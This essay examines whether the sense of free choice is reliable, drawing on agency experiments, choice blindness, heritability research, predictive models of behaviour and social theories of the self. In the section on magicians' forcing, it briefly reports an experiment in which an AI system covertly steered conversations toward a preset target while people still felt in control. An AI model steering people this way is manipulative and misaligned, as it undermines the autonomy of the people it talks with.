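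The 2026 review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism Linking Aging and the Sense of Agency* notes that Wegner's theory has difficulty explaining this dampening. But the comparison account has difficulty explaining why the participants in smocks, who sent no commands to their arms, still felt some control over the arms in front of them. Many researchers therefore combine the two accounts, distinguishing a basic *feeling* of agency, which depends mainly on prediction, from a *judgement* of agency, which also depends on beliefs, context and whether the act succeeded. How easily a person selects an action also affects her sense of control, and she selects it before there is any result to interpret, so the feeling is not wholly worked out afterwards.

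The comparison account only partly supports trusting the sense of choice. If it is right, the student's feeling that she pressed the key is fairly reliable, because movements she did not make would rarely match her brain's predictions. But the match would be just as good if an unconscious process had sent the command to move without any help from her decision. Her feeling that *she* acted may therefore be well founded even if her feeling that her *conscious decision* started the act (initiation) still rests on an inference.

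### Does time shrink when we act?

Ratings of control may partly reflect what participants think the experimenter wants to hear, so many researchers prefer an indirect measure. In an experiment that Patrick Haggard and colleagues published in 2002, participants pressed a button, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a clock like Libet's to report when the press or the tone occurred. Han and colleagues explain that researchers compare these reports with those from trials in which the press or the tone occurs alone. People placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier when one followed the other, so the two seemed closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made participants' fingers twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were, according to *The psychology of volition*. The apparent shortening of the interval after a voluntary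 press is called intentional binding, and researchers have widely used it as a measure of agency.

However, people know when they are about to press a button and do not know when a pulse is about to make them twitch. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, therefore gave a warning signal in every trial. Participants pressed a key, had the experimenter push their finger down on it, or only heard a tone. A tone followed each of these events, and participants estimated the interval between the two. The 43 participants did not judge the interval shorter after their own presses than after the experimenter's. They did judge it shorter after either kind of press than after a tone, so the effect seemed to depend on movement rather than intention.

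Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, drew the opposite conclusion from a virtual reality experiment. Their 26 participants estimated the interval between a button press and a tone at 271 milliseconds (ms) on average when they pressed the button, 335 ms when they watched a virtual hand press it, and 308 ms when the button went down by itself. Wiesing and Zimmermann take the shorter estimate for participants' own presses as evidence that intention makes the interval seem shorter. But participants moved only when they pressed the button themselves, so the movement could explain the difference, as Kong's results suggest.

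Other findings cast further doubt on the measure. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports no intentional binding at any of three delays, and at the two longer ones the interval seemed shorter when participants did *not* act. A conference abstract, also titled *Intentional binding*, reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had average shifts in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome. In *Method matters* (2026), Silver, Tatler and colleagues had online participants either estimate intervals in milliseconds or reproduce them by pressing a key twice, and the two methods often gave opposite patterns.

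Binding can also fail to match people's own judgements. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants gave a computer instructions that led to a final outcome. They judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific, but they showed no binding for it. Didion and colleagues conclude that people lacked the basic feeling of agency. Given the other results, though, binding may be a poor measure of that feeling, so neither illusionists nor their opponents can rely much on it.

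### Magicians who choose for their audience

Feeling that one produced a result is different from feeling that the choice behind it was one's own. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) separates the two using forcing, a family of tricks in which a magician lets a spectator choose but determines the result.

Some forces influence the choice itself. In the visual force, a magician asks the spectator to pick a card in her mind as he flicks through a deck, showing one card slightly longer than the rest. In one experiment, 98% of people picked that card and still reported that they had chosen freely. Other forces don't influence the choice but break its connection with the result. Pailhes, Kumari and Kuhn (2021) studied one of these, equivoque, in *The Magician's Choice*. In equivoque, the magician decides what the choice means only after the spectator has made it. If she points to the object he wants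 her to have, he gives it to her. If she points to the other one, he takes it away and leaves her with the object he wanted her to have.

*The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) tested a card trick called the Criss-Cross force. The spectator cuts the deck wherever she likes, and the magician, who knows the deck's original top card, lays the bottom pile crosswise on the other one. After distracting her with a question, he lifts off the upper pile and invites her to take the top card of the pile below, as if she had cut to it. It is actually the original top card. Only 2 of the 30 people who received this forced card realised that their cut had made no difference. The other 30 participants received the card they had really cut to, and the two groups reported about the same control over the result.

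But the two groups together rated their control at only 47 out of 100. That is reasonable, because someone cutting a face-down deck cannot aim for a particular card even when the trick is honest. The participants were wrong about what happened to the cards, not about what happened in their own minds, and they could have discovered the mistake by watching more closely.

The visual force is more relevant to the dispute about choice. Toida points out that "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "nobody guided me" are different judgements. The spectator did choose a card and may have been able to choose another, but she was wrong to think that nobody had guided her. Toida also cites a 2026 experiment in which an AI system steered conversations towards a target fixed in advance, yet participants still reported fairly high levels of agency. The feeling that a choice is one's own is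 therefore poor evidence that nobody steered it. But spectators have no reason to prefer one playing card to another, and it would be much harder to steer someone's choice of degree after they had thought about it for weeks.

### Giving reasons for what we did

Our feeling of knowing the reasons for our actions may also depend on inference. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour, and explain it with common theories about why people act. In their best-known example, they asked people in a shop which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

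The shoppers clearly didn't know one cause of their choice, but the reasons they gave may still have played a part. Perhaps the last pair they examined seemed to them to have a finer knit, and they chose it for that reason. They would then have given their real reason for choosing it, while being wrong about why it seemed better.

A more dramatic example comes from patients whose brain halves surgeons have separated to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to only the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to only the right half. From a set of pictures, his right hand picked a chicken and his left hand a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The part of his brain that produced this explanation had no information about the snow.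 The case shows that someone can invent a reason immediately and sincerely, without any feeling of guessing. It does not show how often people with intact brains do this, because their speaking half would normally have had the missing information.

### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether healthy people invent reasons for their choices. Participants saw photographs of two women and chose the face they found more attractive. According to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, they could look for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In many of the others, they gave reasons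 for preferring the rejected face, sometimes mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only this face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Hall and colleagues later used the same method to test political views. During a Swedish election campaign, they gave people a survey on issues that divided the two main coalitions and secretly changed some of their answers to favour the other side. People noticed at most 22% of the changes, and many argued for positions they had not taken. Afterwards, nearly half were open to voting for the other coalition, though some of them had been undecided from the start.

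However, people may notice more than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer. In 8 of 30 trials, the computer later showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants pointed out 56% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the experiment, participants correctly picked out 84%. They missed 7% both times. Their pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at the ones they had chosen, even when they did not mention the swap.

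Ten participants reported no swaps during the experiment but later identified an average of almost seven of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Someone who knowingly makes up a reason to be helpful still knows her real one.

People who pick out a swap after an explanation may not have noticed it when it happened, and wider pupils do not prove awareness. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers had explained anything, so it is hard to treat every unreported swap as a failure of insight. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. When the experimenter seems competent,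 people may keep quiet about a swap or doubt their own memory.

The newer results do not eliminate the effect. It is easier to notice a computer showing the wrong photograph eight times than a skilled person swapping similar faces three times, so more of the participants in 2005 may really have been fooled. Politeness is also a less plausible explanation for a changed voting intention than for silence about a photograph.

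### From some mistakes to an illusion

Wegner and Wheatley compare the experience of will to the belief that a rabbit has popped out of an empty hat. But they accept that thoughts which seem to cause acts probably do cause them some of the time. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* is more cautious, and states that the research suggests the experience of acting is "at times illusory".

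Occasional mistakes don't make a whole kind of experience an illusion. People mistake ropes for snakes and think the moon is larger near the horizon, but sight is still not an illusion. Researchers also designed the experiments to produce mistakes, using secret partners, hidden arms and sleight of hand, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They do show that the feeling of having acted is not proof of having acted.

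An illusionist can reply that the comparison with sight is too favourable to the feeling of will. When someone sees a real snake, the snake causes her experience, but on Wegner's theory the causal link between thought and act never produces that feeling. The feeling comes instead from a process that Nahmias (2005) describes as an unconscious inference. The same inference occurs when the student sends her form and when a participant in a smock watches somebody else's hands. The student would have the same feeling if an unconscious process had produced both her thought and her keystroke. The illusionist concludes that even when the feeling is right, it is right by luck.

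This reply is the strongest use of Wegner's work, but its reasoning would also rule out causes that we accept. Wegner and Wheatley think people use the same kind of inference to judge that one billiard ball moves another, and nobody concludes from this that billiard balls never move each other. A smoke alarm uses one mechanism to detect house fires and burnt toast, but it is still useful because smoke usually means fire. The feeling of will responds to evidence in a similar way. In the "I Spy" experiment, it weakened when the word came too early or too late to be a likely cause.

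With billiard balls, though, we can check the inference by taking the first ball away and seeing whether the second still moves. The nearest equivalent for thoughts is the research on if-then plans, in which making a plan changed what people did. This suggests that people are often right to feel that their plan caused their action, though they may still be wrong about what being *aware* of the plan contributes.

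The same argument applies to reasons. If people explain themselves with common theories about behaviour, they will usually be right when the cause is ordinary, such as drinking because they are thirsty, and wrong when it is something nobody would think of, such as the position of a pair of stockings. The student's case lies in between, because a liking for biology and the fear of disappointing a parent are both common reasons to study medicine. She would rather believe the first, and she could sincerely give it as her reason even if the second had moved her. If her mother said she would be just as proud of a historian, and the student still wanted to be a doctor, that would be better evidence that the fear was not her reason.

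## How far do genes, upbringing and circumstances settle what people choose?

The student's liking for biology and her fear of disappointing her mother both have earlier causes. Illusionists who appeal to genes, upbringing and culture assume that such causes largely settle what people choose. Researchers have measured these influences, but mostly by studying why people differ from one another, which is a different question from why one person chose as she did.

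### What twin studies measure

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably explain the extra likeness. Researchers measure likeness with a correlation, which is 1 if twins always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers.

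Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, pooled practically every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for non-identical twins. Let h², the heritability, be the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, and let c² be the share that goes with the upbringing twins have in common. If nothing else makes twins alike, then

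- identical twins: h² + c² = 0.64
- non-identical twins: ½h² + c² = 0.34

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½h² = 0.30, so h² is 0.60 and c² is 0.04. The remaining 0.36 is whatever makes identical twins differ. Researchers call it the "non-shared environment", but *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out that it also includes measurement error and random processes in the body.

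The same calculation gives quite different results for some of the other traits that Polderman and colleagues list:

| Trait | Identical twins | Non-identical twins | Genes (h²) | Shared upbringing (c²) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.53 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
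| Disorders due to alcohol | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The original studies reported an average of 0.49 for genes and 0.17 for shared upbringing. Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap to researchers' choice of statistical models, which usually include shared upbringing only when the correlations in the researchers' own sample suggest it. *Missing compared to what?* notes a similar gap for cognitive traits, where shared upbringing accounts for 0.10 by one method and 0.18 by the other. The average share for shared upbringing is small by either method.

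In 2016 Kaili Rimfeld and colleagues studied a decision much like the student's. English pupils choose at 16 whether to stay on for A-levels, the exams that lead to university, and which subjects to take. The researchers used data from 6,584 pairs of twins to estimate heritability at 44% for staying on and 52 to 80% for the choice of subject.

Heritability describes differences within a group, so these figures do not mean that genes made half or more of any pupil's decision. Among rectangles of equal width, all the differences in area come from height, but it makes no sense to ask how much of one rectangle's area comes from its height. If every child received the same schooling, the heritability of exam results would rise, even though genes would have no greater effect than before.

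A high heritability does not mean that genes act directly on the brain's decisions. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Reading ability there would be partly heritable because genes affect hair colour, even though prejudice would keep those children from learning to read.

### Estimates from DNA

The twin calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of non-identical twins. If friends and teachers treat identical twins more alike, the estimate of genetic influence includes the effects of that treatment. Researchers can now avoid this assumption by comparing the DNA of people who are not close relatives.

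Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, estimated heritability from the complete genomes of 347,630 people in Britain. It averaged 0.28 over 34 traits, and was 0.71 for height, 0.35 for education, 0.17 for ever having smoked and 0.075 for the number of children people had. The figure for education would have been higher if the researchers had not adjusted for geography, because people from the same area tend to have slightly more similar DNA as well as similar schools and job prospects.

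Another problem is that parents' genes can affect a child through the home they create as well as through inheritance. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, examined the school test results of ten-year-olds in 41,761 Norwegian families with DNA from the child and both parents. Common genetic variants seemed to account for 31% of the differences in the children's results, but only 22% once they controlled for the parents' genes.

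Some estimates are lower still. *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?*, a post on a genetics blog, describes a large family study in which the direct effects of common variants accounted for about 7% of the differences in education and 2% in income. Another post on that blog, *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, argues that estimates from twin studies are about twice as high as they should be. That is plausible for education, where geography and family background distort the estimates most, but other geneticists dispute it. The blog also cites a 7.6% estimate for education that includes rare variants, but its margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be 20%. Genes do affect how long people stay in education, but it is unclear whether they account for less than a tenth of the differences or more than a third.

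### Why shared upbringing looks weak

D'Holbach's ambitious man longs for rank because everyone around him has always praised it. If everyone in a twin study had grown up hearing that praise, it would create no differences between them, so the researchers would attribute none of the variation to it. Similarly, in a village where everyone speaks Norwegian, culture explains almost none of the differences in native language, even though it is the whole reason the villagers speak Norwegian.

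More than a third of the studies that Polderman and colleagues pooled came from the United States, and only 5% came from Asia and 0.2% from Africa, so the samples covered much less variety in upbringing than exists in the world. In 1850 hardly any university in Europe admitted women, so the student could not have chosen medicine, whatever her genes. Since then, the rules and people's views of what is suitable for women have changed.

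Shared upbringing also includes only the influences that make siblings more alike. If strict parents made one twin obedient and the other rebellious, the parents' strictness would count as non-shared environment.

Family matters more in some societies than in others. *The total effect of social origins on educational attainment* combines estimates from 18 countries of how similar siblings are in education. The average correlation was 0.46, but correlations were about 0.10 higher in the United States than in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark. These figures include the effect of genes that siblings share, but a child's schooling apparently depends less on her family in the Nordic countries.

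### Children who changed homes

Adoption lets researchers separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes, provided that agencies do not match children to similar parents. In 2004 the economist Bruce Sacerdote studied Korean children whom an agency had placed with American families largely in the order the families applied. Having a mother with a college degree raised an adopted child's chance of graduating from college by 7 percentage points, compared with 26 points for the families' biological children. But parents passed on drinking and smoking as strongly to adopted children as to biological ones. A home can therefore clearly affect some choices, though the 7-point effect is too small to explain most of the differences in college graduation.

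The neighbourhood where children grow up also affects their later lives. In a 2018 study, Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren used American tax records to follow more than seven million families who moved. Families who choose better areas may differ from others in many ways, so Chetty and Hendren compared children who made the same kind of move at different ages. For each year a child spent in the new area, her later income moved about 4% of the way from what was typical of the old area to what was typical of the new one. Suppose children from similar families end up ten places higher in the national income ranking, out of a hundred, if they grow up in the new area. Then a child who arrives at 8 instead of 13 can expect to end up about two places higher (5 × 4% × 10). The pattern also held between siblings, with the younger gaining more from the move, and college attendance followed a similar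 pattern.

An experiment supports this interpretation. In the 1990s the American government held a lottery for housing vouchers that poor families could use only in areas with less poverty. Chetty, Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported in 2016 that children who moved with a voucher before age 13 earned 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the comparison group, while those who moved as teenagers gained nothing.

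Place can also influence what people want to do. In 2019 Alex Bell and colleagues reported that American children who grew up among inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent inventions in it. Girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors were women, but not if they were men. The student grew up with two doctors, and this probably made some difference to her choice. But many children of doctors do not study medicine, and we can't tell from these studies whether she would have chosen it with other parents.

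### Hungry judges and hidden cues

People who doubt free will often cite influences that last only minutes. In the most famous example, Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, then about 65% again after a food break. If going without food makes judges refuse requests, the legal reasons they give do not seem to be their real reasons.

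But the order of the cases was not random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers usually came last before a break and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they allowed for this. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. Judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch will therefore grant fewer requests at the end of a session, even if hunger has no effect on them. His simulations suggest that the original study overestimated the effect. Tiredness or hunger may still influence judges, but the fall from 65% to almost zero is not good evidence of how much.

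Findings from research on social priming, in which slight cues supposedly change behaviour without people noticing, have been harder to replicate. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, the words made no difference. In a second experiment, the words slowed people only when the experimenters expected slower walking. In 2014 researchers testing 36 samples, with more than 6,000 participants in total, also failed to reproduce two other well-known effects, in which pictures of money or of the American flag had seemed to change people's political and social views. Illusionists now have much less evidence that trivial cues control us than they had in 2010.

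### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram's studies of the early 1960s are better evidence of the power of a situation. An experimenter told participants to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied the situation and counted how many people went all the way:

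| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The victim protests from the next room | 65% |
| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The participant must press the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Two fellow participants, also actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant helps | 93% |
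| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |

The historian Gina Perry later found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But when Jerry Burger repeated the procedure in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment.

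When Milgram described his experiment to 110 people, all of them predicted that they would refuse to continue at some point. People clearly underestimate what such a situation would make them do, which counts against their insight into themselves. But even under identical orders, some people obeyed and others refused in most versions of the experiment. The changes that affected obedience were also mostly ones to which a sensible person might respond. Seeing two others refuse shows a participant that refusing is possible, whereas a judge's hunger is no reason to keep a prisoner in jail. A strong influence that gives people a relevant reason may work through their reasoning instead of bypassing it.

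### Predicting how lives turn out

If these influences settled what people do in a way researchers could measure, someone with enough information should be able to predict it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this called the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. They were also shown six outcomes from when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the main carer took part in job training, for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half.

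Teams submitted 160 valid entries. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three of which described the mother at the child's birth, did almost as well. The entries' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and nearly all the entries did badly on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes.

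Few of the six outcomes were really choices. Taking part in job training came closest, and it was among the hardest to predict. But scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes were much rarer than others, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* explains. In the training data, 6% of families had faced eviction, while 23% had a carer in job training. Salganik and colleagues had also removed all genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. The result is strong evidence that a detailed record of someone's childhood leaves most of what happens to her unexplained, though predictions might be somewhat better if they also drew on her genes and where she lived.

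### Predicting single choices

AI models trained on human behaviour do better at predicting choices in the laboratory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama, a general language model, on more than ten million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people whose choices were not in its training data. For each choice, Centaur was given what the person had done so far in the experiment and assigned a probability to every option.

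Centaur predicted people's choices clearly better than the models it was compared with, but far from perfectly. The researchers scored the models by the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the option the person actually chose, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, psychologists' specialised models 0.56 and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, the specialised models 57% and plain Llama 56%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, though some of the experiments offered more than two.

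Some of this success may come from habit. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, describe a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until they swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a player will repeat their last choice will usually be right, because people mostly stay with the same machine. But if it played by itself, repeating its own last choice, it would hardly react to the swap. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In another task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur played much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues could not reproduce the human pattern with Centaur.

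Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that Centaur understands its tasks. When they replaced the descriptions in multiple-choice questions with the instruction "Please choose option A", Centaur often still picked the answers that had been right before. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. Centaur still predicts choices successfully, but both criticisms make it harder to conclude from that success that researchers have found what produces people's choices.

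Centaur also learned mainly what people in general do. Its data did not follow the same person from one experiment to another, as Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Centaur*. They trained a new model on data from 591 people who had each done several tasks, so that it could use a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another.

Other researchers build "digital twins", models that answer new questions as a particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that were based on more than 500 answers per person and predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. People who answered the same questions again gave the same answers only about 82% of the time, so the twins came fairly close to the best accuracy one could expect. But a model can achieve much of this accuracy without knowing much about the individual.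 *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, in one study, models based on long interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency on a social survey, while models that knew only facts such as age and sex reached 74%. In economic games, where people made choices instead of stating opinions, the figure was 66%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also notes that a model can have a low average error simply by staying close to the population average.

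Predictions of human behaviour are improving quickly. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model that predicts individuals' behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general models. Anyone who argues that people choose freely because they are unpredictable may therefore have to give up that argument.

### Prediction and determination

The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge do not refute determinism. The teams knew nothing of what happened in a family after the child turned nine, apart from what they could learn from other families' outcomes, and a chance meeting or an illness in those years may have changed the course of the child's life. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families in depth to find out why such outcomes are hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024).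 A hard determinist can say that causes missing from the data determined the outcomes, and no experiment of this kind could prove her wrong. But she can't then cite the research on genes and neighbourhoods as proof that prior causes settle everything, so her case has to rest on the general argument for determinism.

Accurate prediction is no better as evidence that choice is an illusion. The student's friends could have safely predicted that she would not study accountancy, because she had always found it dull. They would have been right because her choice followed her reasons. If she had been equally likely to choose accountancy, she would have been harder to predict but no freer. The digital twins also rely on people's own earlier answers, so they are accurate partly because people have settled preferences and act on them.

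Nobody has come close to perfectly forecasting the student's choice using only the state of the world before she existed. Such a forecast would be strong evidence that her choice had never been open, at least in the sense libertarians have in mind.

Even a modestly accurate forecast can cast doubt on the student's insight into her reasons if it relies on something she would reject as a reason. The position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's shop was a predictor of this kind. If students' choices of degree followed their parents' hopes even when the students' own interests favoured a different subject, our student would have grounds to doubt that a liking for biology moved her. Authorship is harder to test this way. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues from influences like these that nobody is responsible for what they do, but a correlation cannot show whether a wish that someone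 owes to her parents is any less her own.

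## Is the sense of choice itself learned from other people?

The student's parents may have influenced which degree she chose, and they and other adults may also have taught her to experience the decision as a choice. When she was small, they asked her which jumper she wanted and what she would be when she grew up, and they scolded her for what she did on purpose but not for accidents. Some psychologists and social theorists think people acquire the sense of choice itself through treatment like this. Illusionists can use this idea to support their view. Adults might teach children to feel like choosers, whether or not they are, because people who feel this way are easier to govern or blame.

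### Reward, threat and the feeling of freedom

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1971) explained the feeling of freedom by the way other people control us. His explanation rests on what he called reinforcers, which are consequences that make an animal or a person more likely to repeat the act that led to them. A hungry rat that gets food after pressing a lever will press it more often. Relief from something unpleasant also strengthens an act. Someone who escapes a hot sun by moving into the shade is more likely to do so the next time the sun is hot.

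People control one another with both threats and rewards. A slave works to escape the whip, and an employee works for wages. The slave has a reason to run away or hit back, and so feels unfree. The employee has nothing to escape from and so feels free, although the wages may control what he does just as effectively. Skinner wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that "the mistake is to believe that we are then actually free". On this view, feeling free depends on the kind of control and does not show that control is absent.

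One of Skinner's examples is a government that needs money. If it raises taxes, people move away or vote it out of office, but if it runs a lottery, they hand over the same amount and hardly anyone objects. Another is a prison that offers shorter sentences to inmates who volunteer for dangerous drug trials. Skinner also quoted Rousseau's advice that a teacher should let a child believe he is in control while the teacher arranges everything the child will want. Skinner did not object to people feeling free, and the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page on *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* quotes his later remark that he had wanted social practices that would make people feel freer than ever.

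The examples make it plausible that people overlook control when it is pleasant. But feeling unthreatened is different from having a sense of choice. Someone who hands her purse to a robber feels forced, but she may still weigh the purse against her safety and feel that she decides. The lottery player is right that nobody is threatening him, and he is mistaken only if he takes his feeling to mean that nobody has arranged for him to want a ticket. Skinner's account therefore casts doubt on authorship, the feeling that a choice comes from oneself, but it has little bearing on whether other options are open or whether conscious decisions start acts.

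The linguist Noam Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, attacked Skinner's larger theory that reinforcement and genes explain everything people do. Suppose a doctor persuades a patient to give up smoking by arguing that it will kill her. The argument persuades a rational person because its conclusion follows from its premises. If it worked merely by mentioning pleasant and unpleasant things, it would work just as well with its steps in random order. In the laboratory sense, a reinforcer has to follow the act it strengthens, and the patient has not yet stopped smoking, so the argument is not a reinforcer in that sense. Skinner could still call it one, but the word would then mean little more than "something that influences people". Chomsky concluded that Skinner's thesis is false if he uses his terms strictly and empty otherwise.

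Chomsky granted that a tyrant can make people obey by threatening them or by giving jobs only to those who conform. Such people are not free, but he thought it absurd to conclude that they do not choose. Deciding to conform is quite different from falling off a tower in accordance with Newton's laws, even if an observer could predict both.

The point about persuasion is a strong objection to reinforcement as a complete theory of behaviour, but not to determinism, since earlier causes might determine which arguments a person follows. Chomsky also agreed with Skinner that rewards can restrict freedom. If they can do so without anyone feeling restricted, the fact that the student did not feel controlled is poor evidence that nobody controlled her.

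### Bourdieu and Althusser

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word *habitus* for the lasting tastes, expectations and habits that people acquire by growing up in a particular social position. People improvise from their habitus rather than follow rules, much as a tennis player relies on a feel for the game. But they tend to want what people in their position can usually get. A miner's son may decide that university is not for people like him before any university could reject him, and experience this as his own preference. Bourdieu's idea helps to explain why people rarely notice the limits on their choices. A student choosing between medicine and history, for example, may not notice that they never considered becoming a plumber.

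The Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser came closer to claiming that people learn to see themselves as choosers. In a 1970 essay he argued that ideology turns individuals into "subjects" by addressing them as such. He used "subject" to mean both someone who acts and someone under another's authority. In his example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street, and the person who turns round has accepted that the call is meant for him. He argued that families, schools and churches similarly address people as individuals who are responsible for what they do. People then believe they act freely, and obey without being forced.

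Critics object that a person can turn round at a call only if she can already recognise that it is for her, so the call cannot give her this ability. Althusser said that people are subjects from the start, because a family gives a child a name and a place before it is born. That puts the process earlier but does not explain how an infant comes to recognise itself in what others say. His theory also makes few testable predictions, since he could attribute both obedience and rebellion to how people have been addressed.

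### Seeing a will in others first

In *Open Minds* (2012), the German psychologist Wolfgang Prinz proposes that people first perceive goals and decisions in the behaviour of others and only later apply the same ideas to themselves. In his view, they learn to do this because others act as mirrors. When a father copies his baby's gestures, or says "you want the ball" as she reaches for it, he shows her how her behaviour looks to someone who sees a purpose in it. Prinz regards the will as a social institution that individuals adopt, and they come to control their own behaviour accordingly.

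Chris Frith, a British neuropsychologist, similarly holds that talking about responsibility shapes the experience of agency. The experience is faint and easy to alter, as the experiments with smocks and shared computer mice suggest, and people interpret it using ideas they get from one another. A child who is often asked "Did you mean to do that?" learns to look for an intention behind what she did.

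The sense of choice can't depend entirely on conversation. In the late 1960s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from babies' ankles to a mobile over their cots, and babies two or three months old soon kicked more because kicking made it move. They had learned what their own movements could do long before they could follow a conversation about blame. But nobody knows whether they felt anything like agency, and moving a mobile is much simpler than deliberating.

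### What Americans and Indians call a choice

If people learn to experience themselves as choosers, the experience should vary with what they are taught. In *What Counts as a Choice?* (2010), Savani, Markus and colleagues compared Americans and Indians in five studies and found that Americans were more likely to regard the same kinds of behaviour as choices. Krishna Savani's dissertation, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), describes the experiments. Americans reported making more choices in a day than Indians. That might only mean they had more options, so in two further studies the experimenter subtly led everyone through the same acts, and Americans were still more likely to say they had made choices. Americans also counted more choices than Indians when watching a video of a man spending time in his flat.

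The gap widened for important real-life decisions, which Americans were even more likely to call choices and Indians even less likely. An Indian student might therefore describe applying to study medicine as something her family needed from her, while an American would call the same application a choice. Indians were more likely to call an act a choice when it involved responding to another person.

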